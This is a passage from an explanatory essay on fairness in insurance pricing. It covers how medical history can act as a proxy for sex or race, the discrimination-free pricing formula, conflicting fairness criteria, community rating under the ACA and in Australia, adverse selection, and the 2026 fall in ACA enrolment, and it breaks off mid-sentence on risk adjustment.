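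A lower premium is still a poor substitute for treatment. Someone whose claims are low because no specialist will see them pays less but also gets less care. Their premium may rise once they find a good doctor, since the new treatment will appear in next year's claims. Under actuarial fairness, both premiums are correct because each matches the expected cost at the time, so an objection to the lack of care has to rest on other grounds.

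Poor access to care could make the same person cheaper to a health insurer and more expensive to a life insurer. At the same cost score, the Black patients in the 2019 study had higher blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that differences of this size would correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. A life insurer that tests applicants' blood would probably detect the higher risk and charge more.

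### Surgical history as a record of access to care

A person usually has to be ill to have surgery, but must also reach a doctor, get a referral and be able to pay. A record with no surgery can therefore mean good health or untreated illness. In the 2019 study, Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists than equally ill white patients, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

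An invented example shows how this can affect prices. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 in each group have the same heart disease. In the group with good access to care, 80 of the 100 have had an operation for it. In the group with poor access, 40 have. The yearly figures per person are as follows.

| Person | Medical cost | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No heart disease | $2,000 | 2 |
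| Heart disease, with operation | $8,000 | 10 |
| Heart disease, no operation | $3,000 | 20 |

The insurer trains one model to predict medical cost and another to predict death, using combined data from both groups. Each model's only input is whether a person has had the operation.

| Average per person | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | $2,500 | $2,300 |
| Predicted cost | $2,519 | $2,281 |
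| Actual deaths per 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Predicted deaths per 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The groups are equally ill, but the group with poor access would pay $238 less for health insurance, slightly more than the true difference in cost between them. A care programme that chose patients by predicted cost would reach 80 sick people in one group and 40 in the other.

The death model ranks the groups in the wrong order, and prices based on it are also wrong for some individuals. People who have had the operation pay for their true risk of 10 in 1,000. People with untreated heart disease have a true risk of 20 in 1,000 but pay for a risk of about 2.8, because the model can't distinguish them from healthy people. If the insurer added a test that detects the disease, the premiums of people with the disease would rise sharply, and the group with poor access would pay more on average than the other group.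 The new prices would be more accurate, but they would charge people for not having received treatment.

Different operations also suggest different things about a person's past care. A planned hip replacement suggests that someone had access to a surgeon, whereas an amputation due to diabetes may follow years of inadequate care. The Kaggle premium dataset records only the number of major operations, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Lumiata's procedure codes can, but a model trained on cost would still use the codes to predict spending, regardless of its cause.

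### Health records in underwriting in 2025 and 2026

The NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) put health insurers' use of AI at 70% for managing the use, severity and quality of care, 50% for risk adjustment (which determines payments between insurers for sicker members), and 37% for product pricing and plan design. The last category is too broad to show whether medical history affected anyone's price.

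The evidence is more direct in life insurance. *Bias and Fairness in Modeling and Underwriting* (Brew, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that life insurers had begun to use prescription histories, medical claims and electronic health records. Munich Re's web page *Milliman Irix® Risk Score 3.0 with Medical Data and Credit Data*, online in December 2025, describes a mortality score that combines prescriptions and medical claims with credit data. The reinsurer advises insurers to test the score on their own past customers first.

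Insurers may also become interested in polygenic scores, which combine many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. In 2024, MassMutual and the British company Genomics plc announced free genetic testing for MassMutual's life insurance customers. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* cites this as a sign of insurers' interest, though offering a test doesn't show that the company uses the results in underwriting. The paper also warns that polygenic scores work poorly for populations that are underrepresented in the training data, so using them could increase racial bias.

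MassMutual's process has changed since the 2019 paper. *Information about our life insurance and disability income insurance underwriting practices*, which was online in July 2026, describes a way for people aged 17 to 50 to get up to $3 million of cover without a physical examination or laboratory tests. The company's models can use doctors' records, medical claims, pharmacy databases and credit information. Applicants with diabetes, cardiovascular disease and several other conditions generally have to take the tests.

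Applicants with an "insufficient digital medical footprint", which could include people who have rarely seen a doctor, may also be tested. This is a sensible way to address the problem in the heart disease example, because the insurer no longer assumes that a person without medical records is healthy. However, people with little past care may face a slower application, and MassMutual acknowledges that the choice of route can change an applicant's risk class and premium.

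## A pricing formula that removes inferences about sex or race from health data

Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits. This follows from the 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, named after the Belgian consumer organisation that brought the case. A 2004 directive had banned sex as a rating factor but let member states adopt the exception described earlier, for differences based on accurate statistics. The Court of Justice struck down that exception because it had no time limit.

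The ban does not settle how insurers should treat facts correlated with sex, such as a past operation. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, read EU law as forbidding both direct and indirect pricing by sex. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, cite more permissive European Commission guidelines. Under these, an insurer may use a true risk factor, even one strongly correlated with sex, but may not use a fact that is correlated with sex and has no effect on claims.

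If surgery raises later medical costs for both sexes, an insurer can charge for it. But the surcharge may also include part of the cost difference between women and men, as in the earlier hysterectomy example. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, by Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich, proposes a formula that removes this part.

### From the unaware price to the discrimination-free price

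Let z stand for the facts an insurer may use, s for the protected characteristic and Y for a person's claims. The derivation starts with a model that uses everything:

μ(z, s) = E(Y | z, s)

This is the expected cost of a person with facts z and characteristic s. Charging it would be direct discrimination. If the insurer deletes s and fits the model again, it gets the unaware price:

μ(z) = Σ<sub>s</sub> μ(z, s) × P(s | z)

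P(s | z) is the share of people with facts z who belong to group s. A model trained without s produces the weighted average without anyone calculating this share, because the people with facts z in its data have that mix of groups. Information about sex gets into the price because this weight depends on z.

The discrimination-free price replaces that weight with one that is the same for every customer:

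h(z) = Σ<sub>s</sub> μ(z, s) × P*(s)

The usual choice for P*(s) is the share of group s among all policyholders.

In the following invented example, z is whether a person has had abdominal surgery and s is their sex. One person in five has had surgery.

| | Yearly cost, woman | Yearly cost, man | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past surgery | €3,000 | €2,600 | 70% |
| No surgery | €2,000 | €1,600 | 45% |

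The unaware price is 0.70 × €3,000 + 0.30 × €2,600 = €2,880 for people who have had surgery and 0.45 × €2,000 + 0.55 × €1,600 = €1,780 for everyone else. Women make up 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50% of all policyholders, so the discrimination-free prices give each sex a weight of one half and come to €2,800 and €1,800.

Surgery adds €1,000 to the cost of insuring either a woman or a man, but it adds €1,100 to the unaware price. Women cost €400 more to insure than men, and their share is 25 percentage points higher in the surgery row, so everyone who has had surgery, including men, pays an extra €100 (25% of €400).

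| Pricing method | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex as a rating factor | €2,280 | €1,720 | €560 |
| Unaware | €2,088 | €1,912 | €176 |
| Discrimination-free | €2,080 | €1,920 | €160 |

Deleting sex from the pricing model accounts for most of the reduction in the gap between women's and men's average premiums. The formula reduces it by only another €16. Its main effect is to lower premiums by €80 for people who have had surgery and raise them by €20 for everyone else. The formula removes proxy discrimination, but women still pay €160 more on average because 28% of them have had surgery, compared with 12% of men.

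The correction can also widen the gap between men's and women's average premiums. Suppose women were 30% of people with past surgery and 55% of the rest. The unaware surcharge for surgery would then be only €900, because customers with past surgery would be more likely to be men, who are cheaper to insure in this example. The formula would raise the surcharge to €1,000, and the average amount men pay above women would grow from €144 to €160.

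*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* tests the formula on a simulated health insurer with 100,000 customers. In the simulation, 80% of smokers are women, and women aged 20 to 40 have childbirth costs. A neural network trained without data on sex charged smokers, including men, more for childbirth. The formula removed this effect, even when used with a generalized linear model that fitted the childbirth costs badly, although the resulting prices were inaccurate.

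The problem also arises outside simulations. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) summarises a study of a motor insurer's data by the same four researchers. Under standard models, young members of one ethnic minority would have paid more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

The formula also has a causal interpretation. With the usual weights, h(z) is the expected cost if everyone's surgical history were set to z and the mix of women and men stayed the same. This holds if sex affects both surgery and cost, and nothing missing from the data affects both. The second condition is doubtful for medical history, because the severity of an illness and access to a doctor can affect both surgery and later costs. If that condition fails, the formula still stops the model from inferring sex, but the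 €1,000 surcharge may not be the effect of surgery itself.

### Medical facts that only one sex can have

The example uses abdominal surgery because both sexes have it. For a hysterectomy, the formula requires μ(hysterectomy, man), and an insurer has hardly any data to estimate it.

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* discusses the same difficulty, using a degree from a girls' college as an example. An insurer could give all the weight to women, but this fails if the data also include a fact that only men can have, such as prostate surgery. It could assume that the effect of sex is the same percentage for every medical history, as a simple GLM does, but it could not check this without a comparison group. Or it could drop the fact and lose any information the operation provides about future costs.

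A normal waist-to-hip ratio is different for women and men, so the same ratio can mean different things for their health. The paper also suggests putting such measurements on a comparable scale before they enter the model.

### Four ways to compare groups

The formula controls how a model uses information about a protected characteristic, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what each group pays. Under laws such as Colorado's, insurers must examine those group outcomes, and researchers have borrowed several criteria from machine learning for that purpose. In the table, π is the premium, S is the protected characteristic, Y is the claims and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

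| Criterion | What it requires | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Premiums have the same distribution in every group | π ⊥ S |
| Conditional demographic parity | Groups pay the same on average once chosen risk factors x are equal | E(π \| x, S = a) = E(π \| x, S = b) |
| Equalised odds | Among people with the same claims, premiums have the same distribution in every group | π ⊥ S \| Y |
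| Predictive parity | Among people with the same premium, claims have the same distribution in every group | Y ⊥ S \| π |

To apply them to the surgery example, suppose each person claims either €10,000 or nothing in a year. An expected cost of €3,000 then means a 30% chance of a claim.

| Pricing method | Demographic parity | Conditional parity, given surgery | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
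|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex as a rating factor | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Unaware | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Discrimination-free | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| €2,000 for everyone | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The discrimination-free price fails equalised odds because, among people who made a claim, women had paid €2,168 on average and men €1,981. It fails predictive parity because women who pay €2,800 cost the insurer €3,000 on average and men €2,600. The price that uses sex passes predictive parity because it equals each person's expected cost, so women and men who paid the same premium would have the same chance of a claim.

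Conditional parity cannot distinguish the unaware price from the discrimination-free one, because both charge women and men with the same surgical history the same amount. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) note in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* that when the comparison holds every permitted fact equal, conditional parity only requires the insurer to leave out the protected characteristic. The criterion is stricter when fewer facts count as legitimate. If neither surgery nor any other fact counted, it would require equal average premiums for women and men.

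### Why the criteria conflict

Demographic parity and predictive parity cannot both hold when groups have different average costs. Women's average cost is

E(Y | woman) = Σ<sub>p</sub> E(Y | π = p, woman) × P(π = p | woman)

Predictive parity would make the first factor equal for women and men, and demographic parity would make the second equal. If both criteria held, women and men would have the same average cost, but in the example women cost €2,280 on average and men €1,720. Denuit and colleagues cite the more general result that both criteria can hold only if claims are independent of the protected characteristic.

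Equalised odds and predictive parity conflict for a similar reason. When people either claim or don't, the odds of a claim among members of a group who pay p are

odds(claim | p, group) = odds(claim | group) × P(p | claim, group) / P(p | no claim, group)

Equalised odds makes the final fraction the same for women and men. But 22.8% of women and 17.2% of men claim, so the odds of a claim still differ between the sexes at any given premium, unless the premium predicts perfectly who will claim. No insurer can calculate such a premium. Demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold here only if the premium is unrelated to claims, as when everyone pays €2,000.

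A price can violate demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity even when the protected characteristic has no effect of its own on cost. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, constructed a case in which one permitted fact sets the average claim and a second affects only how much claims vary. Once the insurer knows both facts, the protected characteristic adds no information about claims. Charging the average claim, which seems uncontroversial, still violates all three criteria because both facts are correlated with the protected characteristic.

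Their objection to demographic parity is convincing for a competitive market. Suppose the first fact has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic among one insurer's customers and none among another's. Under demographic parity, only the second insurer may use that fact, and the first insurer has to charge everyone the same. Their objection to predictive parity is weaker because it depends on comparing the whole distribution of claims. Denuit and colleagues compare only average claims among people who pay the same premium, and the uncontroversial price would pass that test.

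### Long-term care insurance and race

A life or long-term care insurer sets a premium that may last for decades, so the premium doesn't correspond to any single year's cost. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) adapts the formula to this case, using data from 1998 to 2020 from the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that interviews people aged 50 and over every two years.

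In the model, a person is healthy, disabled or dead. A person counts as disabled if they are cognitively impaired or have difficulty with at least two of six basic activities of daily living. The four possible transitions are from healthy to disabled or dead, and from disabled to healthy or dead. The sensitive attribute is race, categorized as White, Black or Other. The remaining facts include age, sex, education, income, wealth, smoking, self-rated health and any history of diabetes, stroke, lung disease or heart problems.

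The researchers fitted a Poisson regression, a GLM for counts, to each transition. It estimates how often people with given facts make that transition in a year. They then averaged each estimated rate over the three racial categories, using the categories' shares among policyholders, and calculated premiums from the averaged rates. The imaginary policy pays $1 for every year of disability in return for a single payment at age x:

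premium = Σ<sub>t</sub> 1.03<sup>−t</sup> × P(disabled at age x + t | healthy at age x)

Leaving race out of the model reduced the racial differences in premiums but did not eliminate them. The formula reduced them further, mostly between Black and White policyholders, and hardly changed the gap between White policyholders and the Other category. The study shows the premiums in a chart without percentages, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

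Race was the third most important predictor, after age and years of education, and mattered mainly for the rate at which healthy people became disabled. Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the direct effects of the other predictors, which include education, income and wealth. Anyone who considers it unfair to charge people more for having less schooling will therefore still object to the corrected price.

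The correction also applies only to people who pass underwriting. To imitate a real insurer, the researchers excluded people who were already disabled or reported diabetes, a stroke or severe heart or lung disease. If those conditions are more common in one racial group, a larger share of its members get no policy, and averaging the rates of the people who remain doesn't help those who were excluded.

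### Methods that trade accuracy against fairness

An insurer that wants to bring groups' average premiums closer together has to change more than the weights. It can alter the data before training, add a penalty during training or adjust the prices afterwards. Boonen and colleagues compared several such methods on two motor insurance datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic. These are some of their results for the XGBoost model on a dataset of 100,000 policies.

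| Method | Prediction error (RMSE) | Women's average price ÷ men's | Median difference among similar drivers (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex as a rating factor | 459.10 | 0.743 | −19.96 |
| Unaware | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1.14 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1.25 |
| Sex-related part of each fact removed | 465.78 | 0.946 | −6.17 |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 0.936 | −1.04 |

RMSE measures error, giving extra weight to large mistakes. Even the least accurate method in the table had an RMSE only 1.5% higher than the price that used sex. That method regresses each permitted fact on sex and keeps only what sex can't explain. It came closest to equal averages for women and men, but it produced a larger price difference between similar women and men than the unaware price did.

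The discrimination-free price was slightly further from demographic parity than the unaware price, which can happen for the reason given in the surgery example. It was also slightly more accurate. In theory, no price based on the same permitted facts can have a lower average squared error than the unaware price, so this advantage probably comes from chance or imperfect training.

The combined model uses a neural network to mix two of the other methods. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate models, searched for good compromises between accuracy and three kinds of fairness. To choose one, the researchers gave accuracy, equality between groups and equal treatment of similar people a weight of 30% each, and the estimated effect of a person's sex 10%. Someone has to decide on these weights because the algorithm only finds the available compromises.

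Hansen and colleagues proved that some of these trade-offs are unavoidable. They consider how much the mix of protected groups differs between an insurer's price classes. In the surgery example, charging everyone their exact expected cost takes four classes, each containing only one sex. If the insurer uses two classes instead, women make up 70% of the class with surgery and 45% of the class without. A single class removes the difference, but people who have had surgery then pay far less than they cost. They show that reducing the difference below a certain level requires charging some people more or less than their own expected cost.

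### The data on sex and race

An insurer can quote a discrimination-free price without asking for the customer's sex or race, because h(z) depends only on permitted facts. But to estimate μ(z, s), the insurer needs this information about the people in its training data. Many EU insurers no longer collect data on customers' sex, according to Boonen and colleagues. Asking about religion or sexual orientation would be even harder. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* warns that customers may find such questions intrusive or answer untruthfully, and that collecting the answers could face a legal challenge.

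Later work reduces the information the insurer needs. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) adapts the formula to a neural network that can learn from incomplete data on the protected characteristic. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with customers who do not reveal that characteristic openly. It uses local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's answer before the insurer sees it.

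Suppose software changes one in five answers about sex. Among people who have had surgery in the earlier example, those recorded as women would cost €2,961 on average and those recorded as men €2,747. An insurer that knows the error rate can work back from these figures to the true averages of €3,000 and €2,600, without knowing whether any particular answer is true. But the insurer needs more data for an equally reliable estimate, which could be a serious problem for rare illnesses.

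### Choosing weights and covering the claims

Any fixed set of weights prevents the model from inferring sex, so choosing a set is a matter of judgement. If another insurer's customers were 60% women, its prices in the surgery example would be €2,840 and €1,840 instead of €2,800 and €1,800, even though each kind of customer costs the same at both companies. Hansen and colleagues make the reference population an explicit choice and suggest that a regulator might prefer to use the people who could buy the policy rather than those who already have. A regulator could also prescribe one set of weights for all insurers, but each would then have to check that its premiums still covered its claims.

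In the surgery example, the premiums cover the claims because being a woman adds €400 with or without surgery. If women who have had surgery instead cost €3,600, equal weights give prices of €3,100 with surgery and €1,800 without. Premiums then average €2,060 per customer, while claims average €2,084. To close the gap, the insurer can add €24 to every premium, raise all premiums by 1.2%, or increase the weight on women from 50% to 54.6%. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* describes all three corrections. In its simulation of a health insurer, the shortfall was only 0.2%.

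Zhang and colleagues also found that the formula collected too little, both in simulations and on the US health cost dataset that has no medical history. They appear to have tested it without any of these corrections. Their own α-fair method avoided a shortfall on average by requiring each group of people with the same permitted facts to cover its own expected claims.

This safeguard has a drawback. In the original example, people who have had surgery cost €2,880 on average, so the method must collect at least that much from them. When α is 1 and women and men must pay the same, the result is the unaware price, which includes the €100 that the discrimination-free formula removes. When α is lower, the method can charge women and men different amounts, which EU law forbids.

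Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, impose a similar condition. They look for the smallest change to the probabilities in a pricing model that makes the price insensitive to small changes in the protected characteristic, while keeping expected losses the same for people with the same permitted facts. Their approach is useful for premiums that include an extra charge for uncertainty, but for an insurer that charges only the expected cost, the condition again leads to the unaware price.

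Zhang and colleagues' concern about solvency is still reasonable where insurers compete. If one company charges discrimination-free prices and another charges unaware prices, people who have had surgery save €80 at the first and everyone else saves €20 at the second. The first company would attract customers who pay €2,800 and cost €2,880. An insurer would therefore risk adverse selection if it were the only one to adopt the formula, but a rule that bound all insurers would remove this particular difference between them.

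### Prices set after the model

Insurers often charge customers a different price from the one the model produces. Denuit and colleagues distinguish the technical premium, the insurer's best estimate of cost, from the commercial premium, the price it charges. They argue that fairness matters only for the commercial premium, and that the technical premium should be as accurate as possible so that the insurer can see who is subsidising whom.

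Suppose an insurer calculates discrimination-free prices and then finds that people who have had surgery rarely switch companies. If it adds €100 to their premiums, the difference between their premiums and those of people who haven't had surgery returns to €1,100, as under the unaware price. The adjustment doesn't use sex, and the pricing model would still pass an audit.

Boonen and colleagues leave competition and customer loyalty out of their analysis. Hansen and colleagues include some later changes by treating transfers between price classes as part of the tariff and measuring their average effect on each protected group. Lim and colleagues also prefer to define fairness by the final price where possible. An insurer or regulator could apply this principle by testing the premiums customers were charged.

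### When the illness itself is protected

In all these examples, illness is a legitimate reason to charge more. The formula stops diabetes from acting as a proxy for race, for instance, but keeps the surcharge for diabetes itself. It therefore doesn't help a diabetic customer who complains that the law protects diabetes as a disability.

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* leaves it to lawmakers to decide which characteristics are protected, so an insurer could treat diabetes as a protected characteristic, s, instead of as z. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the ten with diabetes have an expected cost of €700. If the insurer knows nothing else about the applicants, the formula gives all 100 the average price of €430, as community rating would.

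The calculation may not work with a fuller medical history. If the insurer also knows who takes insulin, it needs the expected cost of a person who takes insulin but does not have diabetes, and almost no such people exist. The same problem arises for any treatment that only people with the protected illness receive. The insurer would have to leave such treatments out of the formula or make assumptions that it can't test.

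Denuit and colleagues take a different approach to characteristics such as health or disability that an insurer may use but might have to defend. They propose multicalibration, which requires that

E(Y | π = p, S = s) = p

for every premium p and every group s. In other words, disabled and non-disabled people who pay €700 must each have average claims of €700. An insurer could use the test to show that it does not overcharge disabled customers for their risk. But the diabetic applicants above would pass at €700 each, so the test can't answer someone who objects to paying more for an illness at all.

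## Laws that forbid health insurers to price by health status

In the United States, a diabetic who buys her own health insurance pays the same premium as a healthy neighbour of the same age who buys the same plan. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) has required this since 2014 for individual policies and small employers' plans. The rule is a form of community rating that puts solidarity before actuarial fairness for illness, but insurers can still vary premiums based on other facts.

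### The four permitted rating factors

The US Department of Health and Human Services' final rule, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2013), lets insurers vary premiums for individuals and small employers only by age, tobacco use, area and family size. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the rule, explains in *Market Rating Reforms* that insurers can charge older adults at most three times as much as younger ones, and tobacco users at most 1.5 times as much as non-users. If a 21-year-old non-smoker pays $300 a month, a 64-year-old in the same area and plan pays no more than $900, or $1,350 if he smokes. States can set stricter limits, and New York and Vermont allow no variation by age. A small employer generally has up to 50 employees, though CMS notes that states can widen the definition.

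The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair health insurance premiums* (2020) lets insurers vary premiums only by the factors it lists. A machine learning model therefore can't use shopping or pharmacy records that point to diabetes to set premiums, however well they predict cost. Area is a listed factor and could still act as a proxy for illness, but every insurer in a state must use the same rating areas, so none can single out a neighbourhood where many people have diabetes.

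### Refusals, surcharges and exclusions before 2014

Before the ACA rules, insurers in 45 states and the District of Columbia could medically underwrite individual health policies. Claxton, Cox and colleagues (2016) report in *Pre-existing Conditions and Medical Underwriting in the Individual Insurance Market* that applicants typically disclosed every doctor's visit, prescription and test result from the past year, and authorised the insurer to obtain their medical records. Insurers kept lists of conditions that led to automatic refusal. At least half of the underwriting guides Claxton and colleagues reviewed listed diabetes, organ transplants, pregnancy, pending surgery and recent cancer. One insurer also refused people who took insulin or the blood thinner warfarin.

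Claxton and colleagues used two government health surveys to estimate that 27% of adults under 65, or about 52 million people, had a condition that would have led insurers to refuse them. The share was 30% among women and 24% among men, a difference that pregnancy only partly explains. It ranged from 22% in Colorado and Minnesota to 36% in West Virginia. *Pre-existing Conditions* (Pollitz, 2020) gives an estimate of 54 million people for 2018. Most of these people had cover through an employer or a public programme, so they risked refusal only if they lost it. Insurers turned down about 18% of applications, but many people with health conditions never applied because they expected to be refused.

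Applicants with milder conditions might face a surcharge, a higher deductible or a policy that excluded the condition. The outcome depended heavily on the company. In a test from 2000, insurers considered each imaginary applicant 60 times. An applicant with nothing worse than seasonal allergies got three ordinary offers, 46 with restricted benefits, six with surcharges averaging 25%, and five refusals. An overweight smoker with high blood pressure got two ordinary offers, 25 surcharges and 33 refusals, according to Pollitz. For a child who had had five ear infections in a year, one insurer's guide specified a 50% surcharge and another's specified a refusal.

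Those two decisions probably did not both reflect the child's expected cost, so the old market is a poor example of actuarial fairness, even for people who accept the principle.

People who got a policy could still find that it didn't cover conditions they already had. An Arizona insurer refused to pay for a $90,000 skull operation on a baby born in 2004. Her disorder was present at birth, but her policy began about two weeks later and excluded existing conditions for a year. The state regulator upheld the refusal.

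### The case for the ban and the case against it

One argument for the ban is that it benefits healthy people too. A policy that covers only this year's bills leaves them exposed to a much higher price next year if they fall ill. Community rating prevents that increase, so a healthy person who pays more than her expected cost is also buying protection against becoming uninsurable. The other main argument is affordability. Someone who earns $35,000 cannot afford a $20,000 premium, even if it accurately reflects her expected cost.

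Opponents reply that community rating redistributes money crudely, since a healthy shop assistant may subsidise a well-paid manager with heart disease. Taxes could pay for the same care and take income into account. Before the ACA, 35 states tried something like this with high-risk pools for people whom insurers refused. But the pools charged more than standard premiums and covered only about 226,000 people in 2011, when tens of millions had conditions that could lead to refusal. Tax funding is reasonable in principle, but it depends on legislators continuing to provide the money.

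Opponents also worry that shared prices encourage risky habits, but this concern applies only to conditions that people can influence. Even then, charging people more may not change their habits. Abigail Friedman and colleagues found in 2016 that the ACA's tobacco surcharges reduced the number of smokers with insurance and did not lead more smokers to quit.

### Adverse selection among 100 customers

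The main practical objection to community rating is adverse selection. Suppose that 90 people cost $1,000 a year each to insure and ten people cost $20,000 each. Leaving out the insurer's expenses, the shared price is

(90 × $1,000 + 10 × $20,000) / 100 = $2,900

The healthy people pay $1,900 more than their expected cost, and some may decide to go without insurance. The remaining customers then cost more on average, so the price rises and more healthy people may leave.

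| Healthy people who stay | Total cost | Shared price |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | $290,000 | $2,900 |
| 45 | $245,000 | $4,455 |
| 20 | $220,000 | $7,333 |
| 0 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Economists call this process a death spiral. By the end, nobody has gained, because the ten sick people pay exactly what they would have paid under actuarially fair pricing, and 90 people who would have paid $1,000 have no insurance. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite research showing that a requirement to treat groups equally can make every group worse off, and a complete death spiral would be an example.

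But the spiral need not start. People dislike risk and will usually pay more than their expected cost to avoid it. If every healthy person were willing to pay $3,000, nobody would leave at $2,900. Governments can also give healthy people more reason to buy insurance. A subsidy of $2,000 per customer would lower the price to $900 and cost taxpayers $200,000. A penalty of $1,900 for being uninsured would make going without cover as expensive, on average, as buying it. A public programme could also insure five of the ten sick people, which would lower the shared price for everyone else to $2,000.

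### What happened in the states in the 1990s

Seven states adopted community rating in the 1990s, according to NIHCM, a US health care research foundation. They did so without the federal subsidies that later supported the ACA.

New York introduced one of the strictest of these laws in 1993. Buchmueller and DiNardo, in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, used national survey data from 1987 to 1996 to compare New York with Pennsylvania, which made no reform, and Connecticut, which made a moderate one. The share of people in small groups who had health insurance did not fall in New York relative to either state. However, Buchmueller and DiNardo found a sharp move from traditional insurance, which reimburses bills from almost any doctor, to health maintenance organisations, which limit members to certain doctors. This fits the theory of adverse selection, in which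 healthy people respond to a shared price by choosing more restrictive plans.

These laws work more easily in small employers' plans, because the employer usually pays much of the premium and healthy workers have little reason to drop out. Markets for individual policies did worse. In Washington State, insurers had almost stopped selling new individual policies by 1999. In 2000, legislators let them refuse the sickest 8% of applicants, who could join a high-risk pool instead.

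Clemens (2015), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, found that private coverage in community-rated markets improved significantly when states expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Coverage recovered most where the expansion covered disproportionately many unhealthy adults. This matches what we would expect from the 100-person example when a public programme insures some of the sick. The finding suggests that community rating works better when taxpayers bear part of the cost.

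### The ACA after the enhanced subsidies

The ACA combined community rating with subsidies and a penalty for being uninsured. Congress reduced the penalty to zero from 2019, leaving the subsidies as the main incentive to buy insurance. They limit the share of income that eligible customers pay for a standard plan, so the government pays most of any increase in premiums. From 2021 to 2025, temporary enhanced subsidies made some plans free for people on low incomes and extended help to people on middle incomes.

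Those extra subsidies expired at the end of 2025. The amount customers paid after subsidies rose by 58% on average, according to *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. The number of people with paid-up cover through the ACA's official marketplaces fell by 12%, from 21.8 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. The whole individual market shrank by 18% between June 2025 and June 2026, from 25.2 million people to 20.5 million, according to KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026).

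Healthier people were more likely to leave the ACA Marketplaces, according to KFF's *In Preliminary Rate Filings, ACA Marketplace Insurers Largely Propose Double-Digit Premium Increase* (2026). Insurers estimated that the sicker pool had added about four percentage points to premiums in 2026 and would add another four in 2027. This adverse selection accounts for a minority of the recent increases. The median increase was 20% in 2026, and insurers have proposed about 15% for 2027, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Insurers Are Proposing a Median Premium Increase of About 15%* (2026). The rising cost of medical care and drugs explains more of the 2027 increase than the departures do.

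The US health department explains the fall in enrolment differently. Nelson, Malani and colleagues, in *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, attribute it to the removal or blocking of 2.9 million improper enrolments, including "phantom" customers whom brokers had signed up for free plans without their knowledge. They point out that 40% of people in the free plans they examined made no claims in 2024, compared with mostly below 25% in plans with even a modest premium. But they calculated the number of improper enrolments by subtracting the growth they could explain from actual growth, so any genuine customers they failed to account for would count as improper.

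Fraud alone does not easily explain the result in New Mexico, the only state to replace the lost federal subsidies in full. Its paid-up enrolment grew by 14%, while Ohio's and Oklahoma's fell by about 32%. Fraud and the loss of subsidies are probably both part of the explanation. Insurers received subsidies for phantom customers but paid no claims for them, so removing them would also raise the average cost of the remaining customers. The insurers' figure of four percentage points therefore can't separate the two causes.

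The market has shrunk and become more expensive, but so far it has not collapsed. Enrolment in early 2026 was still higher than in any year before 2024, and most customers still receive some subsidy. Early figures for 2027 are hard to interpret. *Colorado* (Gaba, 2026) reports that sign-ups in the state were 12% lower in early December than a year earlier, but the state had changed its automatic renewals, so more customers had to choose a plan themselves.

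### Community rating in Australia

Australia applies community rating to private health insurance, which people buy on top of a public system that covers everyone. Insurers must accept all applicants and can't charge anyone more because of illness, sex or past claims. They can make new members wait 12 months before covering hospital treatment for an existing condition, which ACA plans can't do.

In Australia, the main exception to equal premiums is a surcharge for joining late. People who first buy hospital cover after age 30 generally pay 2% extra for each year they waited, up to 70%, until they have held cover for ten years. Someone who joins at 40 pays 20% more, whether she is healthy or has cancer. The surcharge discourages people from waiting until they are ill to buy cover. Australia also gives many members a rebate and taxes higher earners more if they have no hospital cover.

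The rebate and the surcharge for late joiners seem to have raised the share of Australians with private hospital cover. That share had fallen to about 30% by the late 1990s and rose to about 45% in 2000, after the government introduced both measures. Because they came close together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Risk adjustment

Community rating gives insurers a reason to avoid sick people. In the example, an insurer that charges everyone $2,900 makes $1,900 on each healthy customer and loses $17,100 on each sick one. Risk adjustment reduces this incentive by moving money from insurers with healthier members to insurers with sicker ones.

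Suppose two insurers have 50 of the 100 customers each. Insurer A has one sick member and insurer B has nine. A's average cost is $1,380 and B's is $4,420. If both charge $2,900, A makes $76,000 and B loses $76,000. A perfect risk adjustment would transfer that amount from A to B. Ignoring differences in age and benefits, the payment per member is

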